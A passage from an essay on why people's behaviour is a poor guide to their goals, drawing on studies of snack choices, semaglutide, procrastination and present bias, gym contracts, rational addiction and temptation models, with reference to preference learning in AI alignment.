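People have more time to think when they choose food in advance. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered free snacks to 200 employees of banks, shops, a hospital and other workplaces in Amsterdam. They could have fruit (an apple or a banana) or a less healthy snack, such as crisps or a chocolate bar. Each person picked one for delivery a week later. When the researchers returned, they pretended not to know what people had picked and let everyone choose again. Many people felt that they should stick to their first choice, and the researchers reminded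 them that they could have anything.

Some people made their first choice just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most were hungry. The researchers varied the time of delivery in the same way, which produced four groups of 50. The percentages for the day of delivery can be calculated from the number of people who switched.

| When they planned | When they would eat | Planned an unhealthy snack | Took one on the day |
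|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| After lunch | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
| Hungry | After lunch | 44% | 82% |
| After lunch | After lunch | 26% | 70% |

Overall, about half planned to have an unhealthy snack, and 83 per cent took one. Depending on the group, between 62 and 82 per cent of those who had planned on fruit switched to something unhealthy, while no more than 8 per cent switched the other way. If people had merely been fickle, many more would have switched from unhealthy snacks to fruit.

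Hunger influenced the plans as well as the eating. People who were hungry when they planned chose more unhealthy snacks, even for a time when they would be full. But misjudged hunger can't fully explain why people changed their choices. The people in the first and last rows were, on average, as hungry when they planned as when they ate, and they still took more unhealthy snacks than they had planned.

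Read and van Leeuwen compare people who abandon their planned food choices to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. These smokers know how strong the desire is because they are feeling it, but they are willing to demand restraint of themselves only later. Economists explain this by the extra weight that people give to whatever is immediate. An earlier survey had found that more women than men thought of sweet foods as pleasurable but unhealthy. Women therefore had more reason to feel divided, and they also departed more from their plans.

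These results do not prove that the plans expressed what people approved of. The participants were not selected as dieters, and the researchers did not ask what they thought they ought to eat. Some may have asked for an apple because it made a good impression and required no sacrifice that day. But they had the same reason to impress the researchers a week later, and most of them still took the chocolate or the crisps. The plans are at least evidence of what people choose when they do not expect to get the food soon.

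### A drug that reduces appetite

An injected appetite drug can make someone eat less without giving her reasons to, whereas reading about heart disease may change her mind about what is worth eating. If the drug makes her eat much less while her goals stay the same, her goals alone did not determine how much she ate before.

Semaglutide, a prescription drug for diabetes and obesity sold under names such as Ozempic and Wegovy, imitates the hunger-reducing gut hormone GLP-1. In *Effects of once‐weekly semaglutide on appetite, energy intake, control of eating*, Blundell, Finlayson and colleagues (2017) gave it to 30 adults with obesity. Each participant took weekly injections of semaglutide for 12 weeks and of a placebo for another 12, with a break between, and neither they nor the staff knew which was which. At the end of each period, the participants spent a day in the clinic and ate as much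 as they liked from lunch onwards.

Participants ate 24 per cent less on semaglutide than on the placebo, about 9,400 kilojoules instead of 12,400. They also reported less hunger, fewer cravings and better control of their eating. They lost an average of 5 kilograms on semaglutide and gained an average of 1 kilogram on the placebo. Novo Nordisk, which makes the drug, paid for the trial and employed several of the researchers.

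Blundell and colleagues measured liking by showing participants pictures of food and asking how pleasant each would taste at that moment. They measured wanting separately, by showing two pictures at a time, asking which food the person most wanted to eat, and secretly timing the answer. Foods got high wanting scores if people chose them often and quickly. Both liking and wanting scores fell for fatty savoury foods, such as crisps, while wanting scores rose for low-fat sweet foods. Participants also ate about 35 per cent less of the fatty savoury food from an evening snack box.

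This somewhat supports the idea that wanting and liking for food usually change together. It also makes semaglutide a less exact test than a drug that changed only wanting. But rating a picture measures expected pleasure, and participants' ratings of their actual meals changed less. On semaglutide, they rated the taste of lunch 8.5 points lower on a 100-point scale, and their ratings of the taste of dinner did not differ significantly.

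#### Food noise

Many patients say the drug quietens "food noise", persistent thoughts about food that they find intrusive or unwelcome. A craving is an intense desire for a particular food, whereas food noise is more about how often food comes to mind and how hard it is to think about something else. A person who wishes she thought less about food disapproves of the pull of food as well as the eating it may lead to.

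In *Food Noise in Obesity*, Ortiz-Martínez (2026) reviews the evidence and finds it thin. The largest direct study of treatment was a survey of 550 people taking semaglutide to lose weight. They answered five questions about how they felt now and how they remembered feeling before treatment. The median score fell from 13 to 6 out of 20, and the proportion who constantly thought about food fell from 62 to 16 per cent. But people who are pleased with a treatment may remember their earlier state as worse than it was, and the survey had no untreated comparison group.

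Researchers have also not agreed on how high a score indicates a problem, or established that food noise is distinct from older concepts. In an Italian study of 1,087 adults that Ortiz-Martínez describes, scores for food noise and preoccupation with food correlated at 0.83. The randomised trials of semaglutide began before the questionnaires existed. They show lower appetite and weaker cravings, which is only indirect evidence about intrusive thoughts.

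#### When appetite returns

Chong, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in Eating Behaviour During Treatment With Obesity Medications*, interviewed 31 patients at a specialist clinic in Dublin. All 16 who were still losing weight said they felt less hunger than before treatment, or none. Of the 15 whose weight had levelled off, five said their hunger had returned, though less strongly than before. Some also described a return of cravings or food noise. One patient had to remind themselves, "no, no, you don't want it".

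Semaglutide may reduce cravings for longer than it reduces hunger. *Beyond Weight Loss* describes a two-year trial in which the drug still helped people control cravings at week 104, but significantly improved hunger and fullness only at week 20. *Changes in Eating Behavior and Food Preferences After Semaglutide or Tirzepatide Initiation* summarises another trial in which the drug suppressed appetite at 20 weeks but no longer differed significantly from placebo at weeks 40 and 60. A patient's intake in the first months may therefore not be a good guide to what she will eat later.

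#### Alcohol

Several of the Dublin patients lost interest in alcohol too. In a 2025 trial, 48 people with alcohol use disorder took semaglutide or a placebo. Those on semaglutide reported less craving and drank less when offered alcohol in a laboratory, but they did not drink on fewer days than those on placebo. In a larger trial of 108 people, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, the share of heavy drinking days fell by 41.1 percentage points with semaglutide and by 26.4 with placebo. The improvement with placebo was nearly two-thirds as large as with the drug, perhaps because people who join such a trial have already resolved to drink less.

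A trial of oral semaglutide in 50 people did not meet its endpoint for craving. Together, the three trials suggest that semaglutide can reduce drinking, but it is unclear whether it does so by weakening the desire to drink.

### What a change in intake says about goals

Suppose a woman wants to lose the same amount of weight as she did before her first injection, but now eats a quarter less. If a model inferred her goals from her meals, its estimate of her goals would change. But if her goals have not changed, her meals from at least one of the two periods are a poor guide to them. Those are probably the earlier meals, because she already wanted to lose weight then.

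The trials do not establish that goals stay the same, because researchers measured appetite and intake, not what participants thought worth eating. Some of the Dublin patients came to prefer plainer food, and their aims shifted from losing weight to maintaining it. But Ortiz-Martínez reports that within a year of stopping semaglutide, people in one large trial regained about two-thirds of the weight they had lost. It seems unlikely that the drug had led them to value food less and that they then changed their minds when the prescription ended.

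An economist might object that nothing about the woman's preferences needed correcting. She prefers to eat more when hungry and less when full, and the drug made her less hungry. Lunch also makes people less hungry, and nobody concludes from this that eating breakfast was a mistake. The objection seems right, but it implies that how much she eats depends on her hunger as well as her goals, and someone who sees only her meals cannot tell how much each contributed.

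The drug also changes more than hunger. One Dublin patient stopped eating after a couple of mouthfuls for fear of vomiting. Others, especially those with nausea, said food had lost its taste, and one compared toast to cardboard. Patients without nausea sometimes enjoyed their meals more because they ate more slowly. In the trial by Blundell and colleagues, nausea ratings were similar on semaglutide and placebo, so nausea probably does not explain the whole reduction, although two people dropped out with stomach or bowel problems while taking the drug. Rutigliani and colleagues conclude from a wider set of studies that no single mechanism dominates and that measured effects on appetite are often small.

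If someone eats less because she feels sick, her new intake reflects her goals no better than her old intake did. A person with anorexia who takes an appetite suppressant may also eat less without changing her mind about what is good for her, and it would be perverse to treat the smaller meals as her real preference. A change in intake therefore can't show by itself whether the old or the new intake better reflects a person's goals. The Dublin patients provided other evidence of their goals by going to an obesity clinic for help before they started the drug.

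## Why people put off what they have decided to do

An addict may crave a drug that he no longer enjoys and wishes he could give up. Someone who keeps putting off her tax return has the opposite problem. She has decided to do it and thinks she should, but feels no urge to. Nandi's examples of this are working and many hobbies, which people feel no urge to do even though they enjoy them.

People procrastinate when they delay a task even though they expect to be worse off for it. Someone who leaves her tax return until a missing bank statement arrives is not procrastinating, because she has a good reason to wait. Economists mostly explain procrastination by how people value the future, and many psychologists explain it by how the task makes people feel.

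### Discounting the future

People usually value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it. Under exponential discounting, its value falls by the same percentage with each day of delay. Someone who prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow will also prefer $100 in 30 days to $110 in 31, because the extra 30 days reduce the value of both amounts by the same factor. She therefore never changes her plans merely because time has passed.

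Under hyperbolic discounting, value falls steeply at first and more slowly later. A reward that is d days away keeps a fraction 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where a higher k means more impatience. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, use the same two sums of money with k set to 1. Tomorrow's $110 is worth only $55 today, so the person takes $100 now. Seen from 30 days away, however, the $100 is worth $3.23 and the $110 a day later is worth $3.44, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. When the thirtieth day comes, she takes the $100. (Few people are this impatient about money, but a smaller k also produces reversals for some pairs of amounts.)

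The same formula can turn someone against a task she has planned. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, imagine a gym membership that costs 1 to buy. Exercising costs 16 one step later, and the benefit of 30 arrives a step after that. With k at 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person joins. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home. Economists call this *time inconsistency*: she abandons the plan merely because the moment has come. Skalse and Abate cite a proof that exponential discounting is the only kind that never leads to it. (An average of two exponential rates is not itself exponential, so it can produce reversals too.)

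Even short delays can change what people choose. The Columbia University lecture notes *Time Preferences* describe an experiment in which thirsty people chose between some juice and twice as much five minutes later. Sixty per cent chose the smaller amount when it was available at once, but only 30 per cent did when they would have to wait 20 minutes for it and 25 for the larger amount.

### The task that is always for tomorrow

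Economists often use a simpler model called *present bias*, which multiplies every payoff after today by a fixed number below 1, called beta. Suppose a woman's beta is 0.5, and filling in a form takes effort that counts as −6 on the day she does it and brings a benefit of 8 later. Doing it today is worth −6 + 0.5 × 8 = −2 to her. Planning to do it tomorrow is worth 0.5 × (−6 + 8) = 1, and never doing it is worth 0. She therefore plans to do it tomorrow. The next day the values are the same, so she puts it off again.

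Her opinion of the form never changes. When cost and benefit both lie ahead, beta shrinks them equally, so her plans follow her judgement that 8 is more than 6. On the day itself, the cost counts in full but the benefit still counts for only half. In the model, what she plans roughly corresponds to approving, and what she does to wanting. The model does not represent a pull towards a reward separately, and treats the conflict as one between the same person's valuations at two different times.

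A deadline helps with some tasks of this kind. If the form brought a benefit of 14, doing it today would be worth 1 and doing it tomorrow 4, so she would still wait. On the last day, however, she would choose between 1 and nothing, and she would fill it in. With a benefit of 8, a deadline alone would fail, because she would rather lose the benefit than do the form that day. She would also need a penalty of more than 2 for missing the deadline.

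### People who foresee the delay

Whether she would arrange such a penalty depends on how she expects to behave. A *naive* person thinks she will act on today's plan tomorrow, while a *sophisticated* person knows she will be as biased tomorrow as she is today.

In work on inferring preferences from behaviour, Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference between naive and sophisticated agents with two simulated diners, Alice and Beth. Both prefer a vegetarian café to a doughnut shop, unless the doughnuts are very close. Alice is naive and doesn't foresee that her preference will change near the shop, so she takes the shortest route to the café, which passes it, and ends up eating doughnuts. Beth is sophisticated and foresees the change, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

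Beth's detour is a simple *commitment device*, a restriction that people place on their own later choices. The woman with the form could give a friend money worth 3 to her and tell him to keep it unless she posts the form tomorrow. Tomorrow she would post it, because doing the form is worth −2 to her and losing the money is worth −3. If she is sophisticated, she knows that she will do nothing without the arrangement, so she would pay a little for it. If she is naive, she expects to post the form anyway, so she might agree to the arrangement if it were free but would see no reason to pay for it.

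Many people may be partly naive, meaning that they expect some bias, but less than they have. The table shows what three women with a true beta of 0.5 would each expect.

| | Beta she expects to have tomorrow | What she thinks doing the form will be worth to her then | Penalty she thinks she needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1 | 2 | None |
| Partly naive | 0.7 | −0.4 | Just over 0.4 |
| Sophisticated | 0.5 | −2 | Just over 2 |

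The partly naive woman can do worse than either of the others. If she sets herself a penalty of 1, she will incur it and still not do the form. Something like this may have happened in *When Commitment Fails*, a field experiment that offered people on low incomes a savings account with a penalty for missed instalments. Clients chose their own savings plan and penalty. Savings rose considerably on average, but 55 per cent of clients defaulted and lost money, possibly because they had set penalties too low to motivate them.

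### Deadlines and a retracted study

For more than twenty years, the best-known evidence on self-imposed deadlines came from a 2002 paper by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch. The journal *Psychological Science* retracted it on 2 September 2026. According to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted*, one of its two main studies followed 99 professionals who had to write three short papers for a course. The other gave 60 students three texts to proofread within 21 days. The paper reported that people would set their own deadlines and that these helped somewhat, but that evenly spaced deadlines set by someone else worked best.

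The data behind these results do not look genuine. In the proofreading study, students with evenly spaced deadlines supposedly made 136 corrections on average, compared with 71 for those with a single final deadline. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2026), in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, a post on their blog Data Colada, found that 18 of the 20 students in the final-deadline group had a "twin" with identical scores on all three texts. They concluded that someone had severely tampered with the data or made them up. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)*, they found 13 altered grades in the other study. Without the alterations, students who spread out their own deadlines did less well than the paper had claimed.

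Wertenbroch said he had never had access to the data. He accepted that much or all of it was false and asked for the retraction. In *An Update* (2026), Ariely wrote that he could not answer the questions about the data from his records or memory.

A replication had already cast doubt on the main result. Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"*, gave 124 people three proofreading tasks, paying 20 cents for each error found and deducting $2 for each day late. About nine in ten of those who could set themselves binding deadlines did so. But neither these deadlines nor evenly spaced ones made a detectable difference to errors found, lateness or pay. Many participants never finished, which makes a small effect hard to rule out, but an effect as large as the original one should have been obvious. A run a year earlier with 120 other people gave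 almost the same results.

Other experiments also found that deadlines do not help people much. In Bisin and Hyndman's *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment* (2014), students strongly wanted to set their own deadlines, but deadlines did not appear to make them complete more tasks. In *Field and Online Experiments on Procrastination and Willpower* (2010), Burger, Charness and Lynham found that regular deadlines neither reduced procrastination on a long task nor made people more likely to finish it. According to Bisin and Hyndman, participants in that experiment earned $95 if they logged 75 hours of study in five weeks. More than 60 per cent of them succeeded without weekly deadlines, compared with about 40 per cent with them.

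A deadline may not help even a person with present bias. A student with a weekly quota can no longer make up for a bad week in a good one, and this loss may outweigh what she gains from starting earlier. Wertenbroch separates the question of whether commitment devices work from whether people want them, and argues that other studies still support the claim that people want them. Hyndman and Bisin's replication also supports this claim.

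### Gym memberships

People's gym contracts are evidence of what they expect of themselves. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), DellaVigna and Malmendier analysed three years of records for 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England. Members who chose a monthly contract costing more than $70 went about 4.3 times a month and paid over $17 per expected visit, although a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit. On average, they gave up about $600 in savings over the membership.

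A sophisticated person might deliberately choose such a contract, because each visit is free once she has paid the monthly fee, which gives her less reason to stay at home. But she would correctly predict how often she would go, whereas users predicted 9.5 visits a month and averaged 4.17. Members also let an average of 2.3 full months pass between their last visit and the end of their contract. Forgetfulness might explain the slow cancellations, and pushy sales staff might also explain the choice of contract, but neither explains why users overestimated their visits.

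Naive present bias explains all of this, but so does plain optimism, if members expected exercise to become easier to fit into their lives than it did. DellaVigna and Malmendier do not choose between the two explanations. They warn against inferring preferences from the contract alone, because an economist who assumed that members had forecast their visits correctly would have concluded that they went at least twice a week.

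Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, also found that gym members overestimated their attendance, in a study of 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. They tested whether demand for commitment devices is good evidence of a self-control problem. Members could choose $80 for certain, or $80 only if they went to the gym at least a set number of times in the next four weeks. The second option can never pay more, so a member seems to have reason to choose it only if she wants to push herself. It was chosen by 64 per cent of members when the target was 8 visits, 49 per cent when it was 12 and 32 per cent when it was 16.

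The researchers also offered members $80 on condition that they went *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Someone who wants to exercise more has no use for this contract, yet between 27 and 34 per cent chose it, depending on the target. About half of those who took a contract to go more also took one to go less. Carrera and colleagues checked that members had not confused the two offers. They think many people misjudged the value of the contracts, so some accepted either kind by mistake.

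Some members, chosen at random, first learned how often they had gone in the past and that people at this gym tended to overestimate their visits. This made them more aware of their present bias but less likely to take a contract to go more. The simple example of the form suggests the opposite, because the sophisticated person in it can choose a penalty that is certain to work. A gym member can't be sure that $80 will get her there in a busy week, and the more realistic she is, the more clearly she sees she may lose the money.

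Carrera and colleagues still found evidence of a self-control problem using a different measure, which was how much members would pay for an incentive to go to the gym. Suppose a member expects to go eight times and the gym offers to raise her reward by a dollar a visit. If she is content with how often she will go, this small increase should be worth about $8 to her. If she would pay more than that, she also values being pushed to go more often. On average, members valued this change in their own behaviour at $1.78 to $3.00 per extra visit.

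The researchers used these and other answers to estimate an average beta of 0.55, but members acted as if they believed it was 0.84. With those figures, the woman with the form would expect that doing it tomorrow would be worth −6 + 0.84 × 8 = 0.72, so she would expect to do it. When tomorrow came, doing it would be worth −6 + 0.55 × 8 = −1.6, so she would not do it.

Members randomly assigned the 12-visit contract went about 3.5 more times on average over the four weeks. But the researchers estimate that people who chose the contracts lost the equivalent of $8 to $19 each on average, depending on the target, because many missed their target and others crammed in visits at the end.

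Their method separates how often people would like to go, how often they expect to go and how often they go. All three figures are the same for a time-consistent person. A sophisticated person correctly predicts how often they will go, but that differs from how often they would like to. For a partly naive person, all three figures differ. A statement such as "I'll go ten times this month" could be a wish or a forecast, so anyone who treats it as a preference has to know which the speaker meant.

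### When a broken plan is reasonable

Demand for commitment is thus weak evidence of time inconsistency, and broken plans may be weaker evidence than they look. In *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, Strack and Taubinsky (2021) point out that people often learn something relevant between making a plan and carrying it out. This new information could explain reversals without any present bias, even if nearly all of them went in the same direction.

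Their example uses the Amsterdam snack experiment, in which many people abandoned their plan to have fruit. Suppose that on the day people have an 80 per cent chance of preferring the unhealthy snack by 1 point, and a 20 per cent chance of having eaten so much that they prefer the fruit by 5. Someone who doesn't yet know which they will prefer should ask for fruit, because the unhealthy snack's expected advantage is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2. If 38 per cent of people are in this position and the rest already know, about half will plan to have fruit but only 20 per cent will choose it on the day, roughly as happened in Amsterdam. Nobody will switch from the unhealthy snack to fruit.

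The same numbers fit some delays at work rather well, though they seem contrived for snacks. A man might plan each week to write a report on Monday in case Tuesday is dreadful. On four Mondays out of five, he learns that Tuesday will be quiet and slightly more convenient, so he waits. A colleague who saw only his plans and actions would think he procrastinates, when he is only being careful. The colleague might reconsider after noticing that the report is always finished by Tuesday night.

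Strack and Taubinsky show that estimates of present bias depend heavily on such assumptions. In their example, someone plans to split a task equally between two dates but on average does only 45 per cent of it on the first. The same data imply a beta anywhere from 0.15, an extreme present bias, to 8.17, which would mean caring far more about later payoffs than immediate ones, depending on what she learned before starting and how her costs vary. They prove that, for a broad class of preferences, such choices rule out time consistency only if people reverse their ranking of two options every time. They know of no study of this kind that found such a pattern.

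Strack and Taubinsky's argument assumes that people predict correctly on average, so it does not explain gym members who expect twice as many visits as they make. In the version published in 2026, they show that researchers can still detect time inconsistency when they can "price out" people's preferences. Roughly, this means comparing the options with something whose value to the person stays constant between the two dates, such as money in the distant future. Carrera and colleagues' dollar values are therefore more informative than a count of broken plans would be.

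### Putting off a bad feeling

A person may put off a two-minute phone call for three weeks. The call takes so little effort that effort alone could explain the delay only if beta were extreme. The psychologists Fuschia Sirois and Timothy Pychyl argued in 2013 that procrastination is mainly a way of managing mood. The thought of the task makes a person anxious, bored or resentful, and deciding to leave it until tomorrow brings immediate relief. Her future self still has to do the task, and may also feel guilty about the delay.

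This can partly be put in the economists' terms. Suppose dread accounts for half of the −6 for filling in the form. Without the dread, doing it today would be worth −3 + 0.5 × 8 = 1, and the woman would do it, even though her beta and the benefit haven't changed. The two accounts still differ over what to change. An economist would bring the benefit forward or add a penalty, though a penalty might add to the dread. Sirois and Pychyl would help her cope with the feeling.

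Present bias and the avoidance of unpleasant feelings also differ in how well they explain what people do instead. Some people clean the kitchen when they should be writing, although cleaning, much like writing, takes effort now and brings its benefits later. Present bias does not readily explain why they prefer one chore to the other. If they are avoiding the feeling that comes with writing, any task that doesn't cause it will do.

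Piers Steel's 2007 meta-analysis of 691 correlations gives each side some support. People procrastinated more on tasks they found unpleasant, and more when the rewards were distant. Impulsive people and those who doubted their ability to do the task also procrastinated more. But neuroticism, a general tendency to feel anxious or low, was only weakly related to procrastination. This is some evidence against the view that people delay to escape bad feelings, since people who have more of those feelings should then delay more. A defender of that view could reply that delay depends on how people handle the feelings a particular task causes.

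Steel's own explanation, temporal motivation theory, combines the two approaches. In this theory, motivation rises with the value of an outcome and the person's confidence of achieving it, and falls with the delay and the person's impulsiveness. Hyndman and Bisin note that motivation therefore grows as a deadline approaches. The correlations fit the theory but don't establish what causes what, because someone who often leaves things late may come to doubt her ability as a result.

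Unpleasant feelings may also distort what people remember about a task. *People may put off work after forgetting how demanding it will be* (Salvador, 2026) reports an online experiment in which some participants received unwelcome news about how much work a task involved. Those who got no reminder were more likely to expect later that it would be easy, and this optimism was linked to doing less of the work early. Someone like this might start too late even without present bias, because she has forgotten why she needed to start early, so a reminder might help her more than a penalty.

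### The hobby that never gets started

Neither account fits the guitarist who enjoys playing but never takes the guitar out. She isn't avoiding an unpleasant task, and the pleasure comes the same evening. Suppose playing is worth 8 to her at once, and the effort of getting the guitar out subtracts 1. If present bias halves the value of anything after today, playing today is worth 7 and playing tomorrow 3.5, so it should make her *more* likely to play tonight.

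People put off even pleasant things. Berman (2016) describes a study of bakery gift certificates by Suzanne Shu and Ayelet Gneezy. Fewer than 10 per cent of people used a certificate valid for two months, but more than 30 per cent used one valid for two weeks. Those who had not used theirs agreed most with statements such as "I kept thinking I could do it later." A naive person might well think this about a trip across town, but it is a less convincing explanation for why someone puts off playing a guitar in the next room.

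An economist could reply that even minutes count as a delay, as they seemed to for the people choosing juice. Suppose tuning and warming up are worth -1 now, and the enjoyment, worth 8, starts fifteen minutes later. With a beta of 0.5, playing is worth 3, so the person will choose their phone instead if using it is worth 4 immediately. This could be right, but an economist who is free to decide when "now" ends could explain almost any choice of how to spend an evening this way.

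Berridge's account of wanting suggests another explanation. If cues trigger the pull towards a reward, a person may feel little pull towards a guitar in its case, however much she would enjoy playing it, while the phone on the table lights up and gives her a new cue every few minutes. Leaving the guitar out on its stand may be enough to get her to play, without a penalty or a better mood.

Because she never plays her guitar, an observer cannot see her enjoy it, and her choices suggest that she does not care for it. Until she plays, the only evidence that she likes it is what she remembers and says. The addict, by contrast, keeps taking the drug, so a camera could at least record whether he still enjoys it.

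## Whether a single utility function can represent the conflict

The dieter, the addict and the guitarist each seem to have more than one ranking of the same options. Sotala used Frankfurt's addict to argue that a utility function cannot represent such a conflict. An economist can reply that one function is enough if it assigns numbers to the right things. A function that covers only meals can record little more than that the dieter prefers cake to salad. If it also covers what she ate last month, or what she had to turn down, it can give the same slice of cake different values in different circumstances.

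In its most general form, this reply is true but almost uninformative. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that a utility function can cover whole sequences of events. Suppose someone buys ten apples and then two oranges. She may value apples more than oranges, but her purchases equally fit a function that assigns 1 to exactly that sequence and 0 to every other. Some function of this kind fits any behaviour, including that of a divided person, but it doesn't help predict what the shopper will buy next week. The reply is informative only if the function is simple enough that future behaviour could show it to be wrong.

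### One decision from several motives

A commenter on Nandi's post raised a related objection. Wanting, liking and approving all affect what a person does, so they are commensurable at least in that respect, and something has to combine them. The commenter worried that the rule for combining them might be very complicated and depend on factors that cut across the three types, which would make learning each type separately less useful.

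The commenter is right about the moment of choice. The dieter either eats the cake or leaves it, and an observer can describe the outcome by giving the chosen option a higher number. Nandi would not disagree, since the post goes on to look for ways of combining wanting, liking and approving. But the higher number is evidence only of which motives prevailed, not that the dieter judged the option better or could compare the two.

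*Beyond Preferences* argues that people cannot always measure their values on a common scale, as utility functions require. Its example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Someone might prefer neither and yet not be indifferent. If she were indifferent, a small bonus such as a free flight should decide it, but it may not. A utility function cannot represent this, because it must either rate the options equally, which means indifference, or rate one higher, which means preference. She still has to live somewhere, and a function fitted to her decision would rate the country she chose higher, as if she had judged it better.

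*Beyond Preferences* proposes a three-stage model. A person first evaluates the options by each of her values separately, then weighs the values against each other as far as she can, and then decides. The second stage can leave some options unranked.

This is a good objection to using one function for everything a person values, but it doesn't describe the dieter's problem. She easily ranks salad above cake, and then she eats the cake. A defender of the single function could therefore admit that some values are incommensurable and still claim that the function represents dieters and addicts. Economists have detailed theories of both.

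### Rational addiction

In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) claim that even strong addictions are usually rational, meaning that addicts follow a consistent plan to maximise one stable utility function. At any moment, an addict's utility is u(y, c, S), where c is how much of the drug he takes, y is everything else he consumes, and S is a stock built up by past use. The stock changes at the rate c − δS, so it grows with each dose and fades at the rate δ. With a harmful drug, a larger stock lowers his utility but increases what he gains from another dose.

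An example with invented numbers shows how this can trap someone. Suppose a man's utility each year depends only on whether he smokes that year and whether he smoked the year before.

| | Does not smoke this year | Smokes this year |
|---|---|---|
| Did not smoke last year | 10 | 11 |
| Smoked last year | 1 | 9 |

Suppose also that he gives each year 80 per cent of the weight of the year before. If he has never smoked, staying that way is worth 10 + 8 + 6.4 and so on, for a total of 50. Starting and carrying on is worth 11 + 0.8 × 45 = 47, so he doesn't start. If he already smokes, carrying on is worth 45 and quitting is worth 1 + 0.8 × 50 = 41, so he carries on. His choice depends on whether he already smokes, even though his utility function is the same in both cases.

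A year of stress can turn the non-smoker into the smoker. If stress made smoking worth 5 more to him for that year, starting would be worth 52, and he would keep smoking after the stress had passed. Becker and Murphy cite soldiers who became addicted to drugs in Vietnam. Most quit after returning to the United States, but many did not.

If addicts plan ahead, distant consequences should affect what they do now. Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that cigarette consumption per person was 34 per cent lower 11 years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on the dangers of smoking. Smoking rates among men aged 21 to 24 fell by more than a third over the same period, although people often think of the young as impatient. Holton and Berridge (2014) note that many older addicts also stop when the incentives are large and clear enough, and give the example of anaesthetists and airline pilots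 who must pass frequent random tests after being caught once.

The theory also predicts that a smoker who learns that cigarettes will become more expensive should cut down before the price rises, because smoking less now will make him want fewer cigarettes later. Early tests compared smoking in one year with prices in the next, and seemed to confirm this. But Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, found these results fragile. Legislators had enacted only 8 of the 160 changes in state cigarette taxes between 1973 and 1996 at least a year ahead, so smokers could hardly have known about most of them that early. When Gruber and Köszegi allowed for separate trends in each state, a higher tax next year went with *more* smoking this year.

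A better test used the gap between the day a state enacted a cigarette tax rise and the day it took effect. Birth certificates in most states recorded how much the mother smoked, providing about four million observations a year. Smoking fell after a rise was enacted but before prices went up. New mothers are not typical smokers, but people who ignored the future would seem to have had no reason to cut down early.

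Later evidence is more mixed. Kaestner and Callison (2018), in *An Assessment of the Forward-Looking Hypothesis of the Demand for Cigarettes*, studied 38 large state tax rises and found general support for the idea that smokers look ahead. However, smokers' ratings of their own health made no difference to how they responded, and people with high incomes responded more than those with low incomes. Both findings contradicted the paper's model.

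### Regret and failed attempts to quit

Many addicts say that they are unhappy and would like to stop. Critics argued that the theory implies that addicts are content, since they are maximising their utility. Becker and Murphy replied that people often become addicted because something has made them unhappy, and that they would be unhappier still without the drug. The smoker in the example can truthfully say he would rather be a non-smoker, since 50 is more than 45, and still have good reason to light another cigarette.

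Becker and Murphy also expect failed attempts to quit. A rational smoker may try a clinic, then chewing gum, then jogging, looking for a method that makes withdrawal bearable. A treatment that raised the value of his first year without cigarettes from 1 to 6 would make quitting worth 46, and he would quit. Becker and Murphy compare smokers who claim they want to stop but can't to single people who say they want to marry but are unable to.

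This is a reasonable account of someone looking for an easier way to stop. It does not explain why a man resolves on Sunday to quit on Monday, learns nothing new overnight, and then smokes as usual. A consistent planner would not have made that plan. The account also does not explain why he might throw away a full packet to keep himself from smoking it later. If he knew he would follow his plan, he would gain nothing by restricting his choices.

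Gruber and Köszegi take such behaviour as evidence of time inconsistency, and add present bias to Becker and Murphy's model. Both versions of the model predict that smokers will cut down when they hear of a coming tax rise, and the predictions are so similar that Gruber and Köszegi cannot tell the two apart with their data. The tax evidence therefore shows that smokers look ahead, but not that they stick to their plans.

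The economist Ole Røgeberg is harsher, calling theories of rational addiction "empirically unfalsifiable" in *Taking Absurd Theories Seriously* (2004). That seems unfair as a description of the prediction about announced taxes, which could have failed. It describes the broader claim that addicts are rational more fairly, because economists kept extending the theory to match more patterns of consumption, as Røgeberg writes in *Addiction Classics* (2020). He accepts the theory as a contribution to rational choice theory but rejects it as an explanation of real addiction.

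### Preferences over menus

A person who throws away her biscuits is choosing what she will be able to eat later. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, use choices of this kind to represent temptation with a single function. In their model, someone picks a menu in the morning and eats something from it at lunchtime. The function assigns a number to each menu, where a menu is simply the set of foods available:

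U(menu) = max(u + v) − max v

Here u is her considered ranking, which she would follow if she could commit to her lunch in advance, and v measures how tempting each food is. At lunch she chooses the food with the highest total of u and v. The last term subtracts the v of the most tempting food on the menu, whether or not she eats it. If she eats something less tempting, the difference in v is the utility she loses by exercising self-control.

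Suppose u is 5 for salad and 2 for cake, and v is 0 for salad. The value of each menu then depends on how tempting the cake is.

| Menu | If v(cake) = 4 | If v(cake) = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Salad only | 5 | 5 |
| Salad and cake | 2 (she eats the cake) | 3 (she eats the salad) |
| Cake only | 2 | 2 |

With v(cake) at 4, cake has a total of 6 and salad 5, so she eats the cake, and the menu is worth 6 − 4 = 2. With v(cake) at 2, salad has the higher total, 5 to 4. She resists the cake, but the menu is worth only 5 − 2 = 3, because resisting reduces its value by 2. In both cases she would rather go somewhere that serves only salad. A person who felt no temptation would value the full menu at 5 and have no reason to avoid it.

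Her considered ranking is close to what she approves of, and temptation is close to wanting. The match is rough because what she would choose in advance may also reflect how much she expects to enjoy it, and the model has no separate term for liking.

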